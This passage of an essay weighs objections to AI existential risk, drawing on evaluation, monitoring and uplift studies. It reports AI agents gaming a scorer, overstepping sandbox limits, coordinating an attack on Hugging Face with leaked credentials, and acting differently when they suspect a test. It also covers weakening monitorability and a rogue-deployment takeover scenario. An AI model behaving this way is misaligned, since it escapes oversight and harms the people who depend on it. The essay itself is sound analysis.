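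The model might have behaved well because it suspected a test. When UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model could notice a test and still behave as it always does. XenoSpectrum notes that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models do better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they are aware of being tested.

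Researchers could compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't, but this is difficult if it suspects a test in 96% of runs. In 1,000 runs, there would be only 40 in which it didn't. If the model misbehaved in 3.1% of those 40, we'd expect to see about one case, which is too few to tell whether the true rate was 3% or 10%.

Anthropic has also checked the model's internal states for signs of suspicion. An investigator with tools for reading these states reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour. In 43% of them, the investigator found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice (Cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. But Anthropic said little about whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse. A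 model might be more careful if it thinks somebody is watching, or more reckless if it thinks the people in the test aren't real.

Developers also rely on monitors, often other AI models, which read an agent's actions and written reasoning and try to stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. In the institute's earlier study of cheating, some models wrote almost no reasoning about the steps that broke the rules, so there was little for a monitor to read. Models may therefore be getting both better behaved and harder to check. If so, a falling rate of misconduct is less reassuring, because monitors may be missing more of it.

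### How quickly are capabilities growing?

None of the models described so far could overpower humanity. Whether later models could do so depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. METR studied this for 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data. It estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

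Kaplan argues that self-improvement has limits, and these results don't refute him. People still direct the research, and a doubling of speed is not a runaway process. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models improved only about twice as fast, so much of the extra work either was less useful than it felt or ran into limits elsewhere. But METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks ahead and some signs that AI would soon contribute more without human direction. Kaplan's argument holds only if the limits lie below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, and METR found nothing to suggest that they do.

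Outsiders can't check all of this. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish, and that METR thought the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

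Faster progress leaves less time for safety work. In Bostrom's five-year scenario, where safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, a risk of 20% would fall to 15.5% by the time superintelligence arrived. If it arrived in two and a half years, the risk would still be 17.6%. AI may also speed up safety research, but only if it does that research honestly. UK AISI has begun to test this by simulating work inside an AI company and checking whether models sabotage safety research. In a letter that British prime minister Andy Burnham quoted in November, the institute wrote that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it remained "highly uncertain" (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

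### From misconduct to extinction

None of these percentages is a probability of catastrophe. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of UK AISI's runs, but that doesn't imply a 21% chance of disaster, or any chance of extinction. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a better score on a test. Even with 1,200 of them working together, they didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the week METR studied, and they didn't try to kill anyone or seize political power.

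Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, nevertheless found the incident alarming. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she gives her personal view that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of themselves running inside an AI company without its knowledge. These agents could weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they might come to control how it develops future systems. If governments and armies also depended on those systems by then, the agents could take power by force.

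One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum listed possible ways an AI could take over, from robots to biological weapons, and thought most wouldn't be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra was predicting only the first step in that time. A third asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on offline computers.

"More than 50% of the way" is hard to assess because nobody knows how much remains. The incident supports Cotra's claims about cooperation and persistence, and she makes a good point that the agents could have been much harder to catch if they had tried to deceive people. But a hidden deployment that lasts for months, control of a whole company and the seizure of military power are further steps that nobody has observed. Extinction would require another step, since a system that had taken power might have no reason to kill everyone, though a permanent takeover would be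 an existential catastrophe even if people survived.

The speculation objection therefore holds for the last links in the chain but not for the first. In 2015 Danaher could complain that no test of behaviour would count for or against Bostrom's warning. Researchers have since measured several links, and some of the results, like the fall from 39% to 3.1%, count against the warning.

### Is a protective AI just as likely?

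People can't lose control of advanced AI if nobody builds it, so under Hansson's test of alternative causes, only a different harm of equal size, such as an engineered pandemic, could cancel out the warning. Judging whether it does again requires comparing the risks with and without AI.

The test of alternative effects is more interesting here, because advanced AI could be well aligned and protect humanity from other disasters.

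A well-aligned AI can save humanity only from a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. That limit applies even if a well-aligned AI is much more likely than a misaligned one, as many people would say. Some evidence supports their view. Mythos 5 stayed within the test in 34 of its 43 runs, and Anthropic's newer models do far better in the sandbox.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that advanced AI is well aligned. In the earlier illustration, humanity faced a 4% risk of existential catastrophe without AI, and AI halved it. The chance that a well-aligned AI saves humanity is then 90% of 2%, or 1.8%. If a misaligned AI leads to an existential catastrophe one time in five, the chance that AI destroys humanity is 20% of 10%, or 2%. AI is then slightly more likely to destroy humanity than to save it, even though it is nine times as likely to be well aligned as misaligned. If a misaligned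 AI led to catastrophe only one time in 20, the chance that AI destroys humanity would fall to 0.5%, and building AI would be the safer choice.

Aligned AI might also protect us from misaligned AI, but, as with the careless rival, that danger wouldn't exist if nobody built advanced AI.

AI could also save us from another catastrophe only if there were a specific threat that weaker AI couldn't deal with, whereas the argument that AI would resist correction applies to almost any wrong goal. A critic can still argue that misalignment is so unlikely that the chance of being saved by AI outweighs the risk.

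### Checkpoints along the way

The best sceptical case is that superintelligence might be possible but would still have great difficulty killing everyone. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues start from the biology of extinction, in which one species wipes out another by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They think none of these applies to current AI.

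AI doesn't compete with us for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and want to keep us alive, just as we want to keep alive the plants that produce our oxygen. To do without us, it would need a fully automated economy, including mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Robots are improving much more slowly than software, so this would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step. AI also can't hunt us unless somebody gives it control of weapons of mass destruction, and governments should avoid doing that however intelligent the AI is. People can limit how much AI changes the environment, because they decide how many data centres to build.

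In their essay, Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely but not impossible, and they support some research on the risk. But they object to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Their point about dependence is strong, and people who warn about AI often pass over it. A system that killed its human suppliers too early would soon stop running. But dependence mostly gives a system a reason to keep people alive only until machines can do their work, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build such machines. The biology is also less comforting than it sounds. Richards and colleagues mention that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and helped to kill three-quarters of all species. The plants didn't compete with those species or hunt them, and they had no goals. An automated industry could similarly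 make the Earth uninhabitable for us as a side effect.

Swoboda and colleagues call this reasoning the checkpoints argument. In their reconstruction, a superintelligence has to pass several checkpoints before it can cause a catastrophe, such as being built, gaining its own resources and getting access to weapons. People can intervene at each one, so they can prevent the catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version when he wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

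Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence are nearly useless. By definition, such a system would be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. It could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. This reply relies heavily on the definition. A superintelligent system wouldn't automatically have a chip factory, and it would still need to persuade enough people to build one. So the physical checkpoints would probably slow it down more than Swoboda and colleagues think, although a slower takeover is safer only if people notice it.

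The Hugging Face incident was a small test of Schmidt's question, with mixed results. OpenAI didn't notice the attack as it happened, but Hugging Face stopped it within days. The agents were noisy and weren't trying to hide from people, so a more careful system would presumably be harder to catch.

Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but see two obstacles. People have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous, and then everybody has to agree not to build it. As evidence that not everybody will agree, they cite the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, which no leading company joined. Companies have since become a little more willing to support a slowdown. The Indian Express reports that when Amodei called for a voluntary one in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump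 and the head of the chip company Nvidia disagreed. But by METR's measure, Amodei's own company was then improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Using this argument to oppose restrictions also raises a problem. The argument reassures us only if people are willing to stop at a checkpoint, and "don't build one" is more or less what Miotti proposes. A critic who says the danger is remote because we can always decline to build superintelligence can't also say we have no reason to decline. If the symmetry objection succeeded, it would remove the reason people need for stopping at a checkpoint.

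Another sceptical argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine is that AI becomes dangerous only when people are careless, so we can reduce the danger by being more careful, without studying superintelligence. The events at OpenAI fit this quite well. Staff gave agents impossible tasks and left them a way to communicate, and somebody had left working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. These are all ordinary mistakes with ordinary remedies. Swoboda and colleagues reply that almost any technological accident involves human failings if one looks far enough back, so pointing to them hardly tells us what to do. We may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which mistakes matter.

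### What has to go right

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne turn the question around in *AI Survival Stories*. They ask those who expect humanity to survive how it will do so, and find four main ways:

- Scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
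- Some powerful systems would destroy us if they could, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Only one of these has to come true, but each faces a difficulty. Companies are putting enormous amounts of money and talent into overcoming the scientific obstacles. AI also might not need to be superintelligent to be dangerous, since millions of systems at about human level could be enough. The agents at OpenAI give some support to this, because together they reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent probably couldn't have reached. A ban requires the whole world to agree, though every country and company would gain from breaking it. Friendly goals are difficult because people and AI systems may want the same scarce resources, and people will try to control the systems, which gives the two a reason for conflict.

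Detection has to work for as long as powerful AI exists, and Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. If oversight has a 99.9% chance of preventing catastrophe each year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

To estimate the total risk, they take the chance that each way of surviving fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply these chances together. They conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that scientific obstacles stop AI and a 10% chance that a ban succeeds if they don't. That leaves a 72% chance that we have to rely on the systems' goals or on oversight. To bring the total risk below 1%, you would have to be about 88% confident in the systems' goals, and just as confident that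 oversight would work if those goals turned out to be bad. People who have watched developers cut misconduct sharply might be that confident about goals. It is harder to be that confident about oversight, because the systems are getting harder to monitor.

The method's main contribution to this dispute is to show that survival stories can be as speculative as stories of destruction. A critic who dismisses every account of an AI catastrophe as guesswork usually has an unstated account of how things will go well, and that account should meet the same standard. But the method also makes the risk look high by assuming that an extremely powerful AI destroys us unless something prevents it. Kaplan, who thinks computers have only the goals people give them, would reject that assumption. His view doesn't fit well in the list of survival stories, because he doesn't think AI needs good goals to be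 safe.

### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control without any AI system resisting them. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, from an accumulative one. In the second, AI causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption. These harms reinforce one another and weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

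Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe another slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, each firm and government has a reason to use it, and the pressure to look after people weakens. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Citizens who might object would also have less money and influence. Eventually humanity might be unable to regain control, even though every AI system had done what its owner wanted.

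The speculation objection is weaker against this version because it doesn't depend on hidden goals or a sudden leap in capability. It depends on competition and the replacement of labour, which are both familiar. It is still conjecture that the loss of control would become permanent and severe enough to count as existential. People might lose much of their political influence and still live well, and *AI Survival Stories* doesn't count the loss of political control as a failure to survive as long as people keep real choices in their own lives.

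The symmetry objection is stronger against Kasirzadeh's account than against a sudden takeover. Loss of trust, cyberattacks and economic crises can all happen without AI, so the test of alternative causes gives the objection some support. AI could also reduce each of these problems, for instance by catching fraud, repairing insecure software or making people richer. We don't yet know whether it makes societies stronger or weaker overall. However, these effects appear gradually and in many countries, so researchers can measure them and compare places that use AI differently. We therefore don't have to treat the possible harms and benefits as cancelling out for long.

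The objection is weaker against *Gradual Disempowerment*. Nothing except AI seems likely to make human work unnecessary almost everywhere, so there is no obvious alternative cause. The opposite, hopeful possibility is that AI makes everyone rich and gives ordinary citizens excellent advice, which would help them defend their interests. That is plausible, but critics would need to explain why governments and companies would keep sharing wealth and power with people they no longer needed. Strong institutions might be the reason. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, while many other oil states have not been democratic. This suggests that the outcome depends on what institutions people set up before the change, and therefore on how much time they have to do it.

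Slow disempowerment also complicates the case for a ban on superintelligence. AI that only matches skilled workers could cause it, and Miotti's ban would leave much of that AI legal. Richards and colleagues want governments to concentrate on present harms such as surveillance, manipulation and AI's effect on workers. Their advice might reduce the existential risk from slow disempowerment more than a ban would.

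## Does the objection hold against misuse of AI for biological and cyber attacks?

The symmetry objection is strongest when applied to misuse, because attackers and defenders want the same abilities from an AI. Kaplan's example was an AI that could design either a deadly virus or the vaccine against it. Many abilities can be used both ways. If an AI can find a flaw in a bank's software, for example, a thief can exploit the flaw and the bank can repair it. By contrast, an AI that seizes power has no natural counterpart among the hoped-for benefits of AI.

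Attackers and defenders don't necessarily gain equally from AI. Nielsen accepts that deep knowledge of nature helps people do both good and harm, but he warns that simple weapons can be very hard to defend against, and that "there is no intrinsic requirement for symmetry". His example is the atomic bomb. Physicists on every side have understood it for decades, but nobody has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

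### What decides between attack and defence

The balance depends mostly on what each side has to spend, how fast it can act, how many people or machines the defence must reach, and whether a single success is enough for the attacker. Software and disease differ on almost all of this:

| | Cyberattack | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Both sides can run the same search for flaws at a similar price | The attacker needs a laboratory and skill, but the defence can cost whole societies billions |
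| Speed of the defence | Developers can send out a repair in days | A vaccine takes months to test, make and deliver |
| Who needs protection | Every machine with the flaw | Much of the world's population |
| Is one success enough? | Rarely, since most victims can restore their systems | Possibly, since the virus spreads by itself |

Kaplan's example leaves out the time between designing a vaccine and protecting people with it. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Even a perfect AI designer would have saved only those few days. AI might also speed up trials and manufacturing, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether vaccinated volunteers fell ill. Meanwhile, if infections double every three days, a thousand cases become a million in a month.

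Some defences avoid this delay. The ventilation, ultraviolet light and wastewater monitoring that Ord recommends work against many different pathogens, so people can install them before an attack. They would probably help more than faster vaccine design would.

The number of attempts matters too. If defences stop 99% of attacks, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred have about a 63% chance. If AI makes attacks so easy that ten times as many people try, the defences must stop 99.9% of them to keep the chance at about 10%. A bank can settle for stopping most break-ins because it can survive an occasional one, but a single successful attack that starts a pandemic might be catastrophic.

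### A head start for defenders

Cyberattacks provide the best evidence of what happens when both sides have the same AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this arrangement, known as Project Glasswing, a "differential access program".

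Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview, so the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two things an attacker needs to do: find a flaw in software, and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. On a combination of about fifteen tests, which mostly measured exploit writing, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months).

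Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free AI use, so part of the increase may have come from more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, one of the world's most heavily checked pieces of software, whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

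So the clearest improvement was in the skill that attackers need most. Defenders can also use it, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves them from chasing false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this may be a large part of the model's practical value.

A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears looked exaggerated. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that by September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Most attackers didn't have the model, so the lack of such a rise doesn't show that it was harmless. We would expect the same result if the head start was working or if the danger had been small all along.

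A head start doesn't last long. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the newest models had beaten even the faster trend. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index, up from 78.5% for the company's previous model (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

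Models that anyone can download are some way behind the leading ones. When the British and American governments tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, but its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the cyber agencies of five allied governments think nobody can now limit these abilities to well-meaning users.

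### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

The rise in attacks had come by November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers mostly combine cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software that security teams wrote to test their own defences.

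The NCSC says that these tools exploit no new kinds of weakness and are easy to detect, and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Attackers can now work faster, more persistently and at lower cost. They can find a forgotten password or key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The defence already exists, but many organisations haven't put it in place. We also can't tell from a phrase like "marked rise" how much damage the attacks did.

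Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. An attacker loses little by accidentally breaking a system, but a defensive AI might shut down the wrong server, so a company's managers and lawyers want to know that an automatic action is safe before they allow it. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he proposes starting with the least risky actions and doing more research on how to prove that they are safe. This imbalance comes from how organisations work and would exist even if both sides had identical AI.

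Over a longer period, AI might favour defenders. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Attackers usually have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. A proof can remove that advantage by ruling out a whole class of flaws at once. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, so this kind of protection was too expensive for most software. But 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's code, and a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't stop attackers from using a password that a company's staff have left exposed online.

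The NCSC expects an AI-powered attack on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*). Such an attack could kill people, but a country can recover from a long power cut. Cyberattacks are therefore unlikely to be an existential risk by themselves, and the biological evidence matters more to this question.

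### How much AI helps people make viruses

Kaplan claims that an engineered virus would be just as real a danger without AI. Researchers can test this by giving AI to some people and not to others.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them the best AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other half had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

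That seems to support Kaplan, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made no difference to people's chances of success, or even lowered them, but it probably didn't triple them. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

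AI makes a much bigger difference to biology work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with ample time. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison with experts was not quite fair, since the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices weren't using the models to their full potential. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information, despite the models' safeguards.

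The two studies suggest that in 2025 AI could supply much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill. People disagree about how long the lack of skill will protect us. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites critics who think researchers exaggerate this barrier. The laboratory trial gives the critics some support, because more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the investigators had expected to be harder.

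The models in both studies are well over a year old. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that a model it tested in April 2026 beat every human expert on its knowledge tests, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a model from June that set new records on three of four. A model's higher scores don't automatically make people better at laboratory work, as the trial showed, but it would be a mistake to treat the 1.4 as current.

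In a newer trial in November 2026, the company Reflection compared its model, Beam, with Kimi K3. Novices used the models to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model helps novices materially. However, there were few participants, one of them an extreme outlier, and the result wasn't statistically significant. A trial like this can't detect a moderate effect, so it is weak evidence that there is none.

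### Do vaccine makers gain more?

None of these trials measured how much AI helps skilled attackers. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists get more from AI than novices do, because they know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. This supports Kaplan's case, because most people who can do advanced biology work on medicine and very few want to start a pandemic. If AI mainly helps experts, it mainly helps the defence. But by the same reasoning, AI would be most dangerous in the hands of the rare expert who does want to start one.

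There is also good evidence that AI can help make medicines. In laboratory tests that OpenAI published in November 2026, its GPT-6.2 model designed small proteins to attach to five targets, including one that some cancers use to hide from the immune system. About 11% of the designs (35 of 322) attached to their target. The model also redesigned parts of six small antibodies, and 70% of the new versions (128 of 182) attached. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives these figures.

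A protein that attaches to its target is still a long way from a safe drug. These results speed up the design stage, which was already the fastest part of making the Covid vaccine. They would help more with cancer and other diseases for which scientists don't yet know what to design.

Specialised models could already do much of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that such models supplied the amino-acid sequences for the first set of designs and helped choose which ones to test. RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had achieved higher success rates in its original study, though the two studies selected their candidates differently. OpenAI's achievement was to get comparable results from a general model that people can instruct in plain language. That is convenient, but somebody who wants the benefits of protein design doesn't always need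 the most powerful general AI.

### Improving a sketch

Nielsen's biological attack scenario is useful because he subjects it to the kind of criticism a threat model should survive. In his first sketch, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent AI for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades known vaccines. On its own, this is only an argument that such an attack is possible, and Nielsen says he doesn't mean it to convince anyone.

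Nielsen first answers the objection that nobody would want to do this. He points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. According to a historian he quotes, police found enough nerve gas to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed only dozens. The example shows that some groups do have the motive, but also that much can go wrong between having a weapon and using it. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

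Nielsen admits that nobody knows whether such a virus can exist. But each of its properties exists in some known virus, and scientists once accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Another objection is that the cultist could search the scientific literature without AI. Nielsen replies that putting together scattered knowledge is a large part of what good scientists do, so a more capable AI should be better at it. The desk-based study by Zhang and colleagues supports his reply, but the laboratory trial shows that knowledge alone isn't enough.

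Nielsen thinks the best objection is that people would stop the attack in other ways. Companies can check orders for DNA, governments can control laboratory equipment, police can watch dangerous groups, and all of them can use AI too. Humanity has dealt with most new technologies by fixing problems as they appear. Nielsen expects this to keep working in the short term, but he doubts that institutions could adapt in time if superintelligence made discoveries much faster. This is still a forecast, but it is now about whether particular defences will keep up, and people can study and improve those defences.

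The hopeful scenario needs the same scrutiny. "AI will design a vaccine" is a real argument only if someone explains who will run the trials, where factories will make several billion doses, and how people will stay alive while they wait. The hopeful argument would be much stronger if governments had paid for spare factories and tested general-purpose vaccines in advance.

### How far a pandemic is from extinction

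Nielsen uses "xrisk" for everything from events that kill hundreds of millions of people to extinction. The shorthand is convenient, but it obscures how much these outcomes differ. If a virus infected 95% of humanity and killed half of those infected, it would be by far the worst disaster in history, and over four billion people would survive. Even if a pandemic killed 99.9% of us, eight million people would be left, far more than lived on Earth for most of our species' history.

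An engineered pandemic would cause extinction only if something else killed the survivors. Nielsen mentions war and failing infrastructure. Extinction would be less likely if the virus killed very quickly or didn't reach remote islands. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from 1% to 2%. If 3.9% of such pandemics lead to extinction, as the experts' 2022 forecasts implied, that adds about 4 percentage points to the risk of extinction over a century. With the superforecasters' figure, it adds about 0.2 percentage points.

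The speculation objection is therefore much stronger against extinction by a virus than against a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions. Governments have good reason to prevent such a pandemic even if they ignore the risk of extinction, and they would use largely the same measures for both.

### Can people keep the benefits and withhold the harm?

The comparison so far has assumed that people must accept all of an ability's uses or none. If developers can withhold help with making dangerous viruses while still helping with vaccines, the benefits of vaccines don't justify helping attackers, even if they outweigh the harm.

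Moonshot tried something like this with its Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and planned to let anyone download. Its developers found hacking material in two stages of the model's training, removed it, and kept the material on general programming (The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*). A version trained without this precaution scored 90.5% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the released version scored 81.0% (The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

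The separation only partly worked. The model failed about twice as often as it otherwise would have, but it was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Hacking depends largely on understanding programs, and a model that writes good programs will understand them. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens might be easier to remove, because ordinary users rarely need it, but we can't conclude that from Moonshot's result.

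Companies can also keep the ability in the model and control who uses it, as Project Glasswing did by choosing the users. OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in both biology and hacking, and releases them with safeguards fitted to each model (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Such controls work much less well once people can download a model. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic pathogens cost only a few hundred dollars. Somebody could likewise put hacking material back into Kimi K3.1 Pro, though they would have to collect it and pay for the training.

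Nielsen's deeper objection is that nobody can separate useful truths from dangerous ones. Quantum mechanics gave us modern electronics and much of modern medicine, and it also helped people build nuclear weapons. But his own examples show that restrictions don't have to cover all the knowledge. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, thought that a simple homemade bomb was possible, and at least two people later worked out plausible designs. As far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. Controls on that material didn't require anyone to give up quantum mechanics. Checks on DNA orders could work similarly if they are good enough, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that, in tests, AI agents have already beaten the median expert at evading them.

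Scientists have also given up a single line of research. Some were working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. When they realised that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, many of them published a warning and publicly abandoned the work. They continued other work in biology, and medicine lost very little.

Some restrictions do also limit defenders. China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software, which few defenders need, but would also restrict the flaw-finding tools that every defender wants. Kaplan's argument regains some force in cases like this, because people have to weigh the attacks a rule would prevent against the repairs it would block. They might still prefer a delay to a permanent rule, as Anthropic did when it gave defenders first use of Mythos Preview.

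Nielsen expects superintelligence to be the hardest case, because he doesn't think anyone could isolate the dangerous part of such a broad understanding. If he's right, misuse is a reason to delay superintelligence until better defences are in place, but not to give up the protein design, software repair and vaccine research that people can already do with weaker models.

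## Does uncertainty on both sides justify doing nothing?

People who can't tell whether advanced AI is more dangerous to build or to go without still have to decide what to do in the meantime. Governments have faced similar problems with chemicals, medicines and the climate. In 1992, the countries at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro agreed on a rule for threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment. Under the Rio Declaration, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such threats.

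This is the best-known version of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that regulators had often ignored possible dangers, such as the effect of asbestos on the lungs, because nobody had proved them. By the time scientists did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The Rio version rules out one excuse for inaction, but it doesn't specify what to do. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They wanted precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out. If governments applied this to AI, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to show that a superintelligence was safe before they built it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the burden of proof falls on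 those who want restrictions.

### A rule that forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, unobjectionable. He attacks the strong version, which he says would require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. He argues that regulations create risks of their own, so the strong version also forbids the regulations it requires. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), he describes it as "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

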